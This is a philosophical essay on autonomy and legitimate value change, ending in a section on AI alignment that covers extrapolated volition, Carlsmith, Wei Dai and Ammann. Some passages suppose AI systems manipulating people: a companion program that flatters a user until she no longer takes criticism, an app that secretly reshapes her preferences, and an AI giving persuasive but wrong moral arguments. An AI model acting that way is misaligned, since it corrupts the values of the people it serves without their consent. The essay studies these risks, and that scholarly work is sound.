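Paul Benson thinks that autonomy depends on a person's sense of her own worth, which other people can destroy. In one of his examples, a doctor treats his excitable, imaginative wife as mentally unstable. She trusts him, and the medical establishment agrees with him, so she comes to think that she is not competent to answer for what she does. Her ability to reason is intact, and she accepts the change for what look like good reasons. Benson concludes that she has lost autonomy because she has lost her sense of her own worth.

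His condition does not rule out some people it might be expected to. For example, a student who has absorbed the fashion industry's view that her worth depends on her looks may defend that view with complete confidence.

Andrea Westlund argues that autonomy requires being ready to answer to other people for one's commitments. She compares two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. One is prepared to take up other people's criticisms, even if they never convince her, and the other is not. Westlund considers only the first autonomous. Unlike Oshana, she therefore thinks that a person can be subordinate and still govern herself.

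Benson (2011), in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, doubts that this condition is as neutral about values as Westlund intends, because anyone who holds herself answerable already accepts a norm about what she owes her critics. Christman, in the same symposium, asks why answering to *people* should matter, since a cleverly programmed machine could ask the questions if the purpose is to check that our values survive good ones. Westlund replies that a deeply deferential person may be quite good at handling objections, but she has no sense that she owes anyone an answer of her own. Having that sense means seeing oneself as one responsible person among others. Stoljar adds the practical worry that a girl who gets no education and never hears her way of life questioned may have no chance to develop this readiness to answer.

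Westlund's *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority* goes further and argues that a person's authority over her own choices depends partly on whether others recognise it. For example, if everyone around a woman hears her "no" as coyness, she can say the word but cannot use it to refuse.

Catriona Mackenzie suggests that these philosophers are describing different dimensions of autonomy. Self-determination is having the freedom and opportunities to make important decisions and act on them, self-governance is having the skills to do so, and self-authorization is regarding oneself as entitled to do so. Oshana's pious woman might reason well and speak for herself confidently while having almost no self-determination. This describes her better than simply calling her autonomous or not, but Mackenzie still has to explain how the dimensions combine, and whether a person can be autonomous if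 she lacks one of them entirely.

### Power that nobody checks

Republicans in political philosophy hold that a person is unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere with her as he pleases, even if he never uses it. In *The Autonomous Life*, Garnett builds on this idea and argues that a person is autonomous to the extent that it is hard for others to subject her to their wills. Someone might inherit a slave but have no interest in owning slaves and leave him alone. The slave can then do much as he likes, but only because his master happens to be in that mood. Similarly, a gullible person is not autonomous just because she has been lucky enough that nobody has yet bothered to deceive her.

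Garnett also defines when one person subjects another to his will. Changing someone's options through threats or offers does not count if she could reasonably have refused. Changing her preferences does not count if she would endorse his intention to influence her by those means if she knew of it. For example, a smoker who hires a hypnotist to help her quit is not subject to the hypnotist's will, but she would be if the hypnotist also secretly gave her a desire to buy the hypnotist's book.

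The endorsement must not itself result from earlier subjection. This condition may seem to bring back the regress of approvals, but Garnett answers that the series must end, because nobody can have performed infinitely many acts of influence. It ends in either an attitude that no one deliberately produced or an influence that the person did not endorse.

This one idea explains why many different things seem to matter for autonomy. Legal rights, confidence in one's own judgment and the habit of critical reflection all make a person harder to control. A school that teaches pupils to question what they learn has less control over what they will believe at forty than a school that drills them. Arrogance also makes people harder to control. Garnett accepts that it increases autonomy but calls it an unattractive way of getting it, since autonomy is only one part of a good life.

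### Sour grapes

A lack of options can also change what people want. In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes tells himself that they are sour. Aesop's fox acquires a false belief, but in *Sour Grapes* (1983) the philosopher Jon Elster was interested in a fox who stops wanting the grapes. He called this change adaptive preference formation. The fox unconsciously turns against the grapes to escape the discomfort of wanting what he cannot have.

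Elster worried about utilitarianism, which judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By this measure, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm once he stops wanting them. A society could then defend denying women an education by pointing out that most of them had stopped wanting one.

Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which a person deliberately shapes her own wants. A Buddhist who trains herself to want less may end up as indifferent to grapes as the fox is, but she wanted her desires to fit the world and knowingly worked to change them. The contrast matters to anyone with a growth meta-preference, because such a person hopes to plan her character. It also shows that adjusting one's wants to one's circumstances is not wrong in itself.

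Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, distinguishes character planning from sour grapes by whether the person ends up with a coherent set of preferences. The fox presumably still likes sweet fruit, so his new distaste for the grapes fits badly with his other tastes. This test works less well for lifelong preferences. Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a poor working woman in India who stayed with a violent husband. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. She may never have expected anything else, in which case her acceptance would have fitted the rest of her outlook and passed this test.

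Outsiders can also mistake a conscious bargain for an adapted preference. Uma Narayan writes about the Pirzadi women, members of a Sufi community in India who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They acknowledge that this limits their education and movements, but they also value the propriety and social standing it brings. They accept this trade-off knowingly, not through a process they are unaware of. One may think they deserve better options, but that is no reason to doubt that they know what they want.

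### Khader's objection

Khader argues that constitutive theories, which make good social conditions part of autonomy, are bad for the people they are supposed to help. Feminists want a concept of autonomy to at least describe a character trait that helps people resist oppression and to limit paternalism, the practice of overriding people's choices for their own good. Khader thinks constitutive theories fail at both when social conditions are bad.

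The existence of an opportunity is not a guide to how to act, so a constitutive theory can offer an ideal of character only if it adds that autonomous people use certain opportunities. But oppressed people lack some of those opportunities. The theory therefore either offers them no guidance or implies that they should act as if they had the opportunities they lack.

Khader's example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour. She straightens her hair, buys expensive clothes and asserts herself only indirectly, because colleagues and clients then find her competent and are less likely to think her aggressive. This helps her career but may also strengthen the expectation that women like her should behave this way. If a theory defines the relevant opportunities by what counts as success in Lydia's own society, the autonomous choice is to keep straightening her hair, and following the ideal means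 accepting her own subordination. If it defines them by what a society of equals would offer, she should behave as if nobody would penalise her for stopping. People would penalise her, so following the ideal would harm her. The harm can be greater in other cases, as when someone reports sexual harassment as if she could not lose her job for it. Such a sacrifice would also achieve little, since changing a norm usually takes many people acting together.

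The objection about paternalism has three parts. The first is that constitutive theories make oppressed people less autonomous than their oppressors by definition. If autonomy is what entitles people to run their own lives, then the oppressed have a weaker claim to run theirs, as their oppressors have long argued.

Constitutive theories also weaken the usual argument against coercion, that it violates autonomy, when on their account the person has little autonomy to violate. If options are part of autonomy, coercion that creates new options could even count as increasing it. Khader cites the editors of a collection on autonomy, who report that some people do reason this way about women with few opportunities and infer that "their choices are not to be respected".

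Finally, these theories make some losses hard to see. If opportunities and self-government are parts of a single good, then more of one can make up for less of the other. Suppose that Lydia has come to enjoy her beauty routines, and a reformer takes them away to widen women's options. On a constitutive theory, her autonomy may have increased. Narayan's veiled women rely partly on income from a shrine whose appeal depends on their visible purity. A reformer who closed the shrine in the name of their autonomy might never learn what they had lost.

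### What defenders can reply

Stoljar replies that her theory supports giving people opportunities but not forcing anyone to take them. Khader answers that some opportunities are hard to create without force. The surest way to give people the opportunity not to catch rubella is compulsory vaccination, and Clare Chambers has defended banning breast implants so that women are not expected to have them. Also, the usual reason not to force people to take opportunities is respect for their autonomy, and constitutive theorists have made that reason harder to use.

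Mackenzie can say that new opportunities improve a woman's self-determination but do not permit anyone to override her self-governance. Khader asks why self-governance should take priority if both are parts of autonomy. If self-governance always takes priority, it looks like the core of autonomy, and opportunity looks like a separate good that already has its own name. Khader also describes a girl whom sexism has kept out of an advanced maths class, and who ends up in it only because she mistook the room number. Khader argues that, on a theory like Mackenzie's, taking the class by accident would count as an exercise of the girl's autonomy.

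James Rocha had suggested instead, in the 2011 symposium, that we could owe people respect because they are capable of autonomy, whether or not they have achieved it. If oppression has turned someone's values against her, she would still be entitled to argument instead of force, since coercing or brainwashing her would not make her autonomous. Garnett's distinction between lives and choices also helps. A Western woman can autonomously choose to marry a Saudi man and move to a country where she will have less control over her life, and others should respect that choice. These replies answer the worry about coercion fairly well, but they do less to address the losses that Khader thinks constitutive theories hide.

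*Defending Relational Autonomy* (Humphries, 2025) argues that theories like Oshana's are hostile to paternalism, because a paternalist needs the kind of power over others that these theories condemn. This is a good argument against people who appoint themselves to rescue others, but it fits awkwardly with Oshana's own statement, quoted by Khader, that "strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed" to protect autonomy. Humphries also accepts that these theories imply that many of us are less autonomous than we suppose, but regards this as a problem with the world rather than the theory.

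The objection about character is easier to avoid, because Oshana can say that she is describing people's condition, as a doctor describes an illness, without recommending that they behave as if they were well. The objection about paternalism seems stronger. Khader's opponents can usually block the harmful conclusion, but mostly by giving special weight to some other part of autonomy. It seems simpler to say that Lydia's values may be her own and that her options are unjust.

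### Whether Maya could have said no

Even if opportunity is not part of autonomy, relational theories suggest asking whether Maya could have refused the influence or left, and whether she could now go back to giving less. A study of her mind and her past could miss these questions.

At the food bank she could have done all three. But suppose her landlord runs it and favours tenants who volunteer. She might read the same arguments, meet the same hungry man and have the same second thoughts, but stopping would put her home at risk.

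If her colleagues in the new city wouldn't mind someone giving nothing, she can drop the habit whenever she likes. If they would stop inviting her to lunch, she fails Stoljar's test, at least if we extend it from oppressive norms to ordinary ones. Relational theorists can therefore say something about drift, which was the hard case for historical theories. Two lawyers might drift away from legal aid at the same pace, one at a firm that would gladly have let her go back and the other at a firm that would have ended her career for it. Garnett's account helps less with pure drift, because it requires the person to be subject to somebody's will.

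This view handles the app case much better. Maya can delete the app, but she cannot refuse experiments she has never heard of. Mele's condition did not count her as compelled, because she wanted to be generous. Garnett considers the means as well as the end. If Maya would have objected to secret testing, the company that runs the app has subjected her to its will, even though she wanted the result. The company could also decide next month to make her thrifty. As long as she doesn't know what the app does, she relies on the company's goodwill, rather as the slave relies on his master's.

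Nothing physically stops Maya from leaving the companion program either. But she can no longer take in criticism, so she is unlikely to see a reason to leave. She fails Westlund's test because she no longer answers to anyone. Garnett's account has the odd result that she is in one respect harder to control than before, because flattery has made her less open to everyone's influence except the program's.

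None of this shows that Maya's generosity is not her own. If her colleagues would have shunned her for giving nothing, but she has never wished to give less, it would be odd to say that the generosity belongs to them. But the consequences of refusing matter for Christman's first test, because they affect what we can conclude from her lack of resistance. Her going along is fairly good evidence that she accepted the process if she had little to lose by refusing. If she would have lost her friends or her home, she might have gone along without accepting it.

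## The view that good reasons or good values decide

Some philosophers would start by asking whether Maya had good reason to become more generous. Someone could answer all the earlier questions about her mind, her past and her surroundings without considering this. These philosophers think a change of values is growth if the person was responding to good reasons, or if the change leaves her better able to see them, whatever she thought of how she came to change.

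Suppose a school makes a sixteen-year-old visit a care home every week for a term. He resents the visits and tries to get out of them, but comes to see that the residents' loneliness matters. Because he resisted the process, his new concern fails the first of Christman's 1991 conditions. A philosopher who judges the change by the reasons for it can still say he has grown, because loneliness really is bad and he used not to see it.

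Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, argues that autonomy is mainly the capacity to discern what genuinely matters and to pursue it, and that authenticity is secondary. This sort of capacity is usually called *normative competence*, the ability to recognise the reasons and standards that bear on one's choices and to act on them.

Maya's reading and volunteering showed her reasons to give. The app and the new city did not reliably do so. The same app could have made her thrifty, and stingy colleagues would have passed on a stingy habit, so she was lucky to end up with a good value. The later effects of a change also count. If giving leads Maya to notice people she used to walk past, her drift has made her better able to see reasons, and she has grown even though she never weighed the change. The companion program makes her less able to see reasons because it leaves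 her unresponsive to criticism.

### The dictator's son

The best-known example comes from the debate about responsibility. In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, Wolf (1987) imagines JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. He spends his days with his father and takes him as a model. As an adult, he has people imprisoned, tortured or killed on a whim. Nobody forces him, and when he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, his answer is a resounding yes.

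JoJo therefore passes Frankfurt's test, but Wolf doubts that he is responsible for what he does, because she thinks he lacks a kind of sanity. She does not base this doubt on his having had no part in forming his deepest values, since that is true of everyone to some extent. Under the traditional legal test, a person is sane if he knows what he is doing and knows whether it is right or wrong. Wolf adapts this test to add a third condition for responsibility. A person must be able to govern her actions by her desires and her desires by her deeper self, and, third, her deeper self must be able to tell right from wrong. Wolf thinks many slaveholders and Nazis also partly failed the third condition.

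Wolf expected readers to share her verdict on JoJo. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, tested this by giving each of three versions of the story to about 30 students, who rated JoJo's blameworthiness from 1 to 7. A dictator with no stated upbringing averaged 5.8. The JoJo who grew up at his father's side, cut off from the outside world, averaged 4.77, and nobody thought he was free of blame. In the third version, JoJo spent a year abroad at 21, saw leaders who treated their people with respect, and came home to torture anyway. He averaged 4.93, but with groups this small, the difference from 4.77 could easily be due to chance.

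A bad upbringing thus seems to reduce blame without removing it. Faraci and Shoemaker also point out that JoJo may be able to learn that cruelty is wrong even though he doesn't know it now. This matters more for growth than the question of blame does, because if JoJo merely does not see what is wrong with torture, the right experience might still show him.

### Education and indoctrination

The historical theories had trouble separating indoctrination from an ordinary upbringing. Wolf answers that only some upbringings leave people unable to recognise what matters.

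A girl whose parents raised her to care about other people's pain could hold that value in the same way JoJo holds his. She took it on before she could assess it, now endorses it fully, and could no more give it up than JoJo could give up his. A procedural test has trouble telling the two upbringings apart. Its defenders could say that JoJo never met an alternative, but the third JoJo did, and the girl may never have heard a serious defence of cruelty. Wolf can say that the girl's parents taught her to see that other people's pain matters, which JoJo's father raised him not to see.

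Good values are not enough, though. A school could drill its pupils to repeat that cruelty is wrong and punish anyone who asked why. The pupils would hold a correct view, but the same drill would have taught them the opposite view just as firmly. They would lack the understanding that lets people recognise cruelty in a case nobody has listed for them, such as a joke that humiliates a new classmate. This is a reason to prefer the version of the theory based on people's ability to see reasons over one based only on which values they end up with.

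The theory also applies to the young people who reasoned their way into ISIS. Their arguments may have become more elaborate while they lost sight of what their victims stood to lose. But calling this change in them a loss already assumes that the victims' lives matter.

### Norms that harm the people who hold them

Natalie Stoljar applied normative competence to women who have absorbed oppressive norms. Lee (2022), in *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*, explains that Stoljar begins with the "feminist intuition", the idea that preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous. Stoljar's example comes from Kristin Luker's book *Taking Chances*, a study of women who could easily get contraception but risked sex without it and later had abortions. Luker thought they had weighed the pros and cons rationally. Some of the norms the women mentioned were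 that it is unseemly for a woman to plan for sex and that bearing children makes her worthier.

Stoljar argues that these women pass the usual procedural tests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Benson had made a similar point against Christman, arguing that a woman may have absorbed a norm so deeply that she would not have resisted it even if she had noticed herself acquiring it. Stoljar locates the problem in the norm itself. The idea that motherhood makes a woman worthier is false, and women who have internalised it cannot see that it is false.

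Elizabeth Sperry replied that some of Luker's women may have seen it well enough. In the 1960s women had strong economic reasons to marry, and if men wanted proof of fertility, a woman had to take that into account whether or not she agreed. Another woman stopped using contraception because the burden of it spoiled sex for her. Sperry's point is good, but it concerns whom the theory applies to and doesn't refute the theory itself.

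Lee's own objection to Stoljar's account concerns oppressors. She borrows from Diana Meyers the figure of a "macho male" who thinks a man should dominate his wife, sometimes beats her, and respects himself for it. Like the women in Luker's study, he has absorbed a false norm that he cannot recognize as false, so Stoljar's account makes him as non-autonomous as they are. Lee finds this implausible because he risks less by defying his norm. If he stopped beating his wife, some friends might think him soft, whereas a woman who insisted on contraception could lose her chance of marrying. Lee concludes that autonomy also depends on social standing, a view close to Oshana's.

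This seems right about how much control the man and the women have over their lives, but it is a weaker objection to using normative competence as a test of growth. Although he has more power and it would be fairer to hold him to account, he could be just as blind to a false norm as they are, and none of them grew by absorbing it.

### Whose values do the work

Anyone who applies Wolf's test has to decide what is right, and will naturally use their own values to do so. If a daughter loses her faith, a devout father may conclude that she has stopped seeing clearly, while a secular father may conclude that she has begun to. Critics say that this turns self-rule into "right-rule", in which a person governs herself only if she agrees with the judge.

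Tests of authenticity that claim to be neutral may have the same problem, though less visibly. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) ran three experiments on when people think that a change or a feeling reflects someone's "true self". In the first, 130 people read about characters who had changed for the better, for the worse, or in a neutral way, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. The participants chose whether each change came from the character's true self, a "surface self" learned from society, or neither. They were much more likely to choose the true self when the change was for the better.

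The second experiment had 201 participants and used changes that appealed to either liberals or conservatives. One character went from sexist to egalitarian, for example, and another from unpatriotic to patriotic. Each side saw more of the true self in the changes it favoured. The effect was small, with a partial eta squared of 0.04, which means it accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in answers, setting other effects aside.

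The remaining experiment concerned a man called Mark whose feelings conflict with his beliefs. In one version he is an evangelical Christian who thinks homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. In the other he is a secular humanist who thinks homosexuality is fine but has negative feelings about same-sex couples. The percentages below, which Faraci and Shoemaker, in *Good Selves, True Selves*, report, are for people who said that only Mark's feelings expressed his true self:

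| | Attracted to men, believes it is wrong | Dislikes same-sex couples, believes they are fine |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 57% | 38% |
| Conservatives | about 26% | 68% |

People tended to see the side of Mark they agreed with as his true self. If they had a fixed theory of the self, such as that feelings go deeper than beliefs, the two columns should look alike.

*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated the first two experiments with 803 Americans. On average, people attributed 2.72 of four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of four bad ones. The effect was smaller than in the original but clear. The political effect was far larger, at 0.35. On a nine-point scale, liberals gave the liberal changes 6.11 and the conservative ones 4.89, while conservatives gave them 5.57 and 6.63.

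In the same data, people still attributed more than half of the bad changes to the true self, so approval affects these judgments but does not fully determine them. People also do not always tie the true self to morality, according to *People can find their true selves outside moral pursuits*, which reports four studies with 2,911 participants.

Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that people may be giving others the benefit of the doubt. In a scenario they gave to 307 people, a racist called Tom spits on a black man who has fallen. Participants blamed Tom less, and thought the act expressed his true self less, if he had learned racism growing up on an isolated island than if he had become a racist despite a decent upbringing. When Tom helped the man up instead, the island upbringing did not lower either rating. People may look for an outside cause mainly when they want to excuse something. That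 would fit how parents talk about brainwashing when a son joins a sect they dislike, but seldom when he joins their own church.

These results should make us more careful about the cases philosophers use to test their theories. Readers may excuse Mele's kind woman and credit Phil partly because they hate killing and like charity, and not only because Phil still acts like his old self. All four of Maya's routes lead to the same generosity, so approval of the result cannot explain why the routes seem different. It could, however, explain why none of them seems very alarming. One way to check is to imagine that the same app had secretly made a generous woman thrifty.

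Defenders of the view that good reasons decide can accept all of this. They think people are right to consider where a change ends up and go wrong only when they misjudge it. The results are a bigger problem for supposedly neutral tests, if people apply them strictly to changes they dislike and leniently to the rest. But liberals and conservatives cannot both be right about Mark, and each side will consider itself the competent judge. Knutzen denies that such a view has to be politically illiberal. One can think that a neighbour is missing good reasons without thinking that anyone may take her decisions away from her.

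### If there are no moral facts to see

Wolf writes as if there were facts about right and wrong that a sane person could recognise. Faraci and Shoemaker call this "too strongly realist". A philosopher who thinks that no moral facts exist independently of our attitudes cannot say that JoJo fails to recognise such a fact, and so needs another account of what makes a reason good.

She could appeal to the person's own standards, and many real cases of growth fit that description. A manager who values fairness may discover that he has been promoting his friends, and he improves by his own standards if he stops. But Beth's new standards came from the dean, and JoJo's favour torture, so growth by his own standards would make him a more consistent tyrant.

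Benson's early account instead requires the ability to recognise and apply the norms that suit a particular domain, such as friendship or work. It does not require knowledge of an objective morality, so it avoids relying on moral facts, but the norms of a domain can be bad. JoJo, for example, has an excellent grasp of the bad norms of his father's palace.

The most promising reply is to rely on improvements that nearly everyone recognises, such as replacing false beliefs with true ones. The woman whose doctor husband convinced her that she was unstable would be better off by almost anyone's standards, including her own, if she learned that this was false. Further requirements soon bring back disagreement. Even impartiality is controversial. *Commentary on "Sanity and Irresponsibility"* notes that it conflicts with ethical egoism, the view that right and wrong depend on one's own interests.

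Correcting false beliefs helps the anti-realist rule out some changes in values, but it helps much less in deciding which changes to accept. If a woman came to despise her sister because of a forged letter, and would stop if she learned of the forgery, hardly anyone would call the change growth. But a woman who thinks motherhood makes her worthier may have no false belief that a doctor or a historian could correct. JoJo could know exactly how much his victims suffer and enjoy their suffering. The anti-realist can still condemn him, but she does so as someone who hates cruelty, and she has to admit that he would not accept her standard.

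## The view that a person's earlier wishes about change decide

An anti-realist who wants a standard that the person herself accepts can look to what she wanted before she changed. Maya wanted to become generous, and she presumably also had some idea of how she wanted to get there. On this view, a change is acceptable if it happens in a way that fits the meta-preferences the person held beforehand, or those she would have held after reflecting on them under ideal conditions. Versions of this view are common among anti-realists who write about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values.

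The view gives the same results as Christman's 1991 conditions on Maya's four routes, because both depend on what she would have thought of the process. The companion program fails for a simpler reason, since hardly anyone wants to lose the ability to hear criticism.

The view also helps with the lawyer who drifted away from legal aid. On her first day, she can say that she is willing to learn from clients and judges but does not want her aims to follow whatever the partners admire. Those wishes rule out much of what happened to her but leave room for her to learn from the job. The view helps less with JoJo. If his father raised him to want only changes that make him more like his father, his growing cruelty fits his earlier wishes and so counts as legitimate.

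### Fred and the two boxes

The best-known idealised version is extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as a goal for a very powerful AI. In his opening example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but his volition is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

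Yudkowsky extends this idea from facts to character. He defines our volition as what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* puts it more plainly as what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, considered all the arguments, and knew themselves perfectly.

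A person's wish to be better can override what they have decided. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve. He says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is hatred. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. Fred's wishes also affect how the extrapolation runs, since it should include only the desires he would want it to include.

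The extrapolation may lead to someone Fred would not recognise. Yudkowsky calls the distance short if Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation, medium if he would need a long education first, and long if he would find the result incomprehensible. He suggests that our distant selves should be able to stop us more easily than they can direct us. If they valued cheesecake enormously for reasons we could not grasp, we would have little reason to fill our lives with it, but we should probably avoid destroying the cheesecakes we have. He recommends that friends extrapolate only a short distance for each other. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should drop the matter, because people extrapolate badly and like to meddle.

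### Choosing how to reflect

If ideal reflection decides which changes are acceptable, someone has to specify what it involves. Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, divides a reflection procedure into an environment, which determines what the person can do, and a strategy for using it. In Gloor's favourite environment, the person lives comfortably with a superintelligent AI adviser that tries not to favour any values. She can experiment on simulated copies of herself, for instance to find out what she would have valued if she had read the philosopher Peter Singer later than she did. If she trusts an experiment enough, she can let one of the copies choose her values.

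A person with an open-minded strategy learns as much as possible before forming convictions, while a person with a conservative strategy protects some convictions from the start. Maya could decide now that she will never accept a theory on which her sister matters no more to her than a stranger, or she could leave that open. Gloor thinks neither strategy is best for everyone. Even the most open-minded person has to make judgements when she sets up her reflection, and she may be better at judging ordinary moral questions than at designing experiments on her own mind.

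Many of these judgements could affect the result. Years of solitude might distort her thinking, but if she brings friends, she may come to share their values. Nobody in the mansion needs rescuing, so she may never feel the urgency that leads some people to devote their lives to a cause. She might also ask for a simulation to learn about pleasure and then spend centuries in it.

Gloor concludes that a person's ideal values may be under-defined, meaning that even all the facts about her may not single out one set of values as hers. This need not be a problem. For example, someone who wants to be athletic may discover that sprinters and marathon runners are athletic in different ways, and choose to train as a sprinter.

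### Carlsmith's doubts about idealised selves

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the theory that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of her would value it. It is hard to say which idealised version counts. Enough brainwashing could make anyone want to eat bricks, so the process that produces the idealised version must be of the right kind. An anti-realist cannot define the right kind as the one that leads to the moral truth.

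A mind that could hold full information would be more like a god than a human being, so giving a person full information is less neutral than it seems. Carlsmith imagines such a version of himself, called Galaxy Joe, with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe recommends a world of tiny mirror-like machines, which he can only describe as something like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith cannot tell whether Galaxy Joe has found something precious or has gone badly wrong.

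Ordinary books raise the same doubt. Suppose a novel containing no falsehoods or logical errors regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about it may call it brainwashing, but if she reads it, she will say it gave her an insight. One possible test is whether the influence would have worked whatever its content. This test counts against Maya's app, which could have made her thrifty instead. But the novel passes, since it works because of its content. A person's love of her home town does badly, since she would have loved another town if she had grown up there.

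There are three objections to letting the altruist's present wishes decide whether the novel counts. First, she may be torn about how to reflect. Telling her to use the best kind of reflection wouldn't help, just as a club that disagrees about voting rules can't settle the matter by voting under the best rule. Second, it is unclear why a wish about one's desires should outrank the desires themselves. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Harriet wants her colleague to suffer and wishes that she didn't. Most people will side with the wish, but maybe only because it is kinder. If Harriet felt compassion and wished she were harder, they would probably side with the compassion. Third, if the altruist's present wishes about reflection settle everything, those wishes can never be mistaken.

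Using idealised wishes instead of the person's earlier ones is circular, because we would already have to know how to idealise them. The person's later approval of the process is not enough either, as Carlsmith argues, because brainwashing could also produce that approval.

Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has automatic authority over us. A friend of his worried that his own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, because people have to choose which advisers to trust, real or imagined. This answer is reassuring for the friend but makes the view less useful as a test. If the app has already influenced Maya by the time she decides how much authority her earlier wishes have, those wishes may no longer protect her from it.

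### Whether people reason safely

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, doubts the idealised view's assumption that people's values generally improve when they have more time, knowledge and options. An AI system that recognises images can fail on pictures unlike those it learned from, or on pictures that someone has subtly altered to fool it. Wei Dai suspects human values have the same weakness. They may make sense only in a fairly narrow range of situations, and outside it our reactions may be close to random.

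An AI could corrupt people's values while sincerely trying to help them. It might give them power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up, or offer pleasures that part of their mind could not resist. It might also, at their request, produce moral arguments that were extremely persuasive but wrong. A person who had approved of being changed by argument would then have approved of her own corruption.

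People who set out to change others' values would have an advantage. A manipulator can easily check whether his target has accepted the new value, whereas a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful discussion. She could block all messages, but then she would also stop learning. A fanatic loses little by blocking them, since he thinks he has nothing left to learn.

One of Wei Dai's readers replied that gut feelings protect us. If a grand theory implies that we should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, our revulsion is a sign that we should stop. Wei Dai agrees that reflection often goes wrong but thinks gut feelings also come from limited experience. If a computer game accidentally evolved creatures that seemed sentient, gut feelings would not much help its owner decide whether she may shut it down if she saves it first. Wei Dai later suggested that we can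 use gut feelings and explicit reasoning to check each other, though sometimes both are wrong in the same direction.

Another reader asked how a person's values could be wrong if those values are the standard. Wei Dai answered that it doesn't seem right to treat random behaviour as someone's real values. An anti-realist can accept this if the person also wouldn't want their random behaviour treated that way.

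Wei Dai suggests reducing the danger by relying on idealised people who live in a familiar, supportive environment and meet strange ideas only when they are ready. But too much shelter would be a mistake. The journalist Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique until he voluntarily underwent it. He already knew it was unpleasant, but the experience taught him something that descriptions had not.

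### Daniel, Elsa and the love of jazz

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann puts less weight on ideal reflection and more on whether a person can steer a change while it is happening. She develops this argument in a series of posts, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*.

Ammann's main example concerns two people who come to love jazz. Daniel once fell asleep at a concert, but he suspects that his friend hears something in jazz that he is missing. He listens closely for several weeks, struggles at first, and eventually loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Ammann thinks that Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not.

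Ammann proposes that legitimacy depends on self-determination, which comes in degrees. Its aspects include how far the person herself drives the process and whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. Ammann borrows from the philosopher Agnes Callard the idea that someone can act on an inkling of a value before fully grasping it. This explains how Daniel's old self could guide him towards a value he did not yet have. In a less clear case, a recommendation system shows Finley video after video about jazz until Finley becomes obsessed. Finley had no inkling to start with, and the system may encourage compulsive watching, but Finley has much more control than Elsa.

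By this test, Maya has little control over the app's hidden experiments, and she has less control over the companion program the longer she talks to it.

One of Ammann's readers thought that people worry too much about such influence. When we join a new group, the reader argued, we wear its values like a mask and in time come to hold them, which is fine. This is a fair point about drift, since few people would object to the new city changing Maya without much effort on her part. Ammann can partly accommodate it, because Maya could still drop the habit, but the two aspects of self-determination then support different conclusions.

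Another reader suggested that a change could be acceptable even if the person could not correct its course. The change might be like crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway would be dangerous. If the person's present self and extrapolated self both endorse the crossing, it seems fussy to object. Ammann sees the appeal but doubts that each person has a single extrapolated self, or that we could find out what it would accept. She admits that her test would forbid some good changes, such as pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, but she thinks abandoning it would risk much worse outcomes.

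### The risk of blocking a legitimate change

Ammann also argues that AI systems should not hold back legitimate changes. She says a society that stopped people from pursuing new interests and ideals would restrict their freedom even if it left their current values alone. Adapting an argument from John Stuart Mill, she adds that we have often been wrong about what matters, so we should protect our ability to change our minds.

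AI systems could block changes without forbidding anything. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of *value collapse*, in which stating a value too precisely narrows people's attention. A student who judges her education by her grades focuses on whatever they measure. If she is losing her curiosity, she is less likely to notice and therefore to do anything about it.

Ammann expects powerful AI to make this worse. A person who reads job applications may discover a quality her firm had never thought to look for. An AI that ranks applications by the firm's existing criteria will be better at finding candidates who meet them and better at ignoring everyone else. Similarly, if George asks an AI assistant to suggest a hobby and it considers only what he already values, he may never discover a kind of life he would have come to love.

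Strict enforcement of earlier wishes could have the same effect. Suppose that at twenty Maya listed books and arguments as the only approved ways for her values to change, and an assistant held her to the list. This would protect her from the companion program, but it might also keep her from the food bank and the hungry man she met there.

### When earlier wishes are a poor guide

Maya's list is too narrow, but a looser one would raise other problems. If she approves of "experience", it is unclear whether an evening of flattery counts. A person's earlier wishes may also be the product of manipulation. Elsa's cult could first teach her that the best way to grow is to trust its leader, and everything he taught her afterwards would come by a route she had approved. To exclude this, the view would need a separate test of whether the wish about change was her own, perhaps one based on how she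 came to have it.

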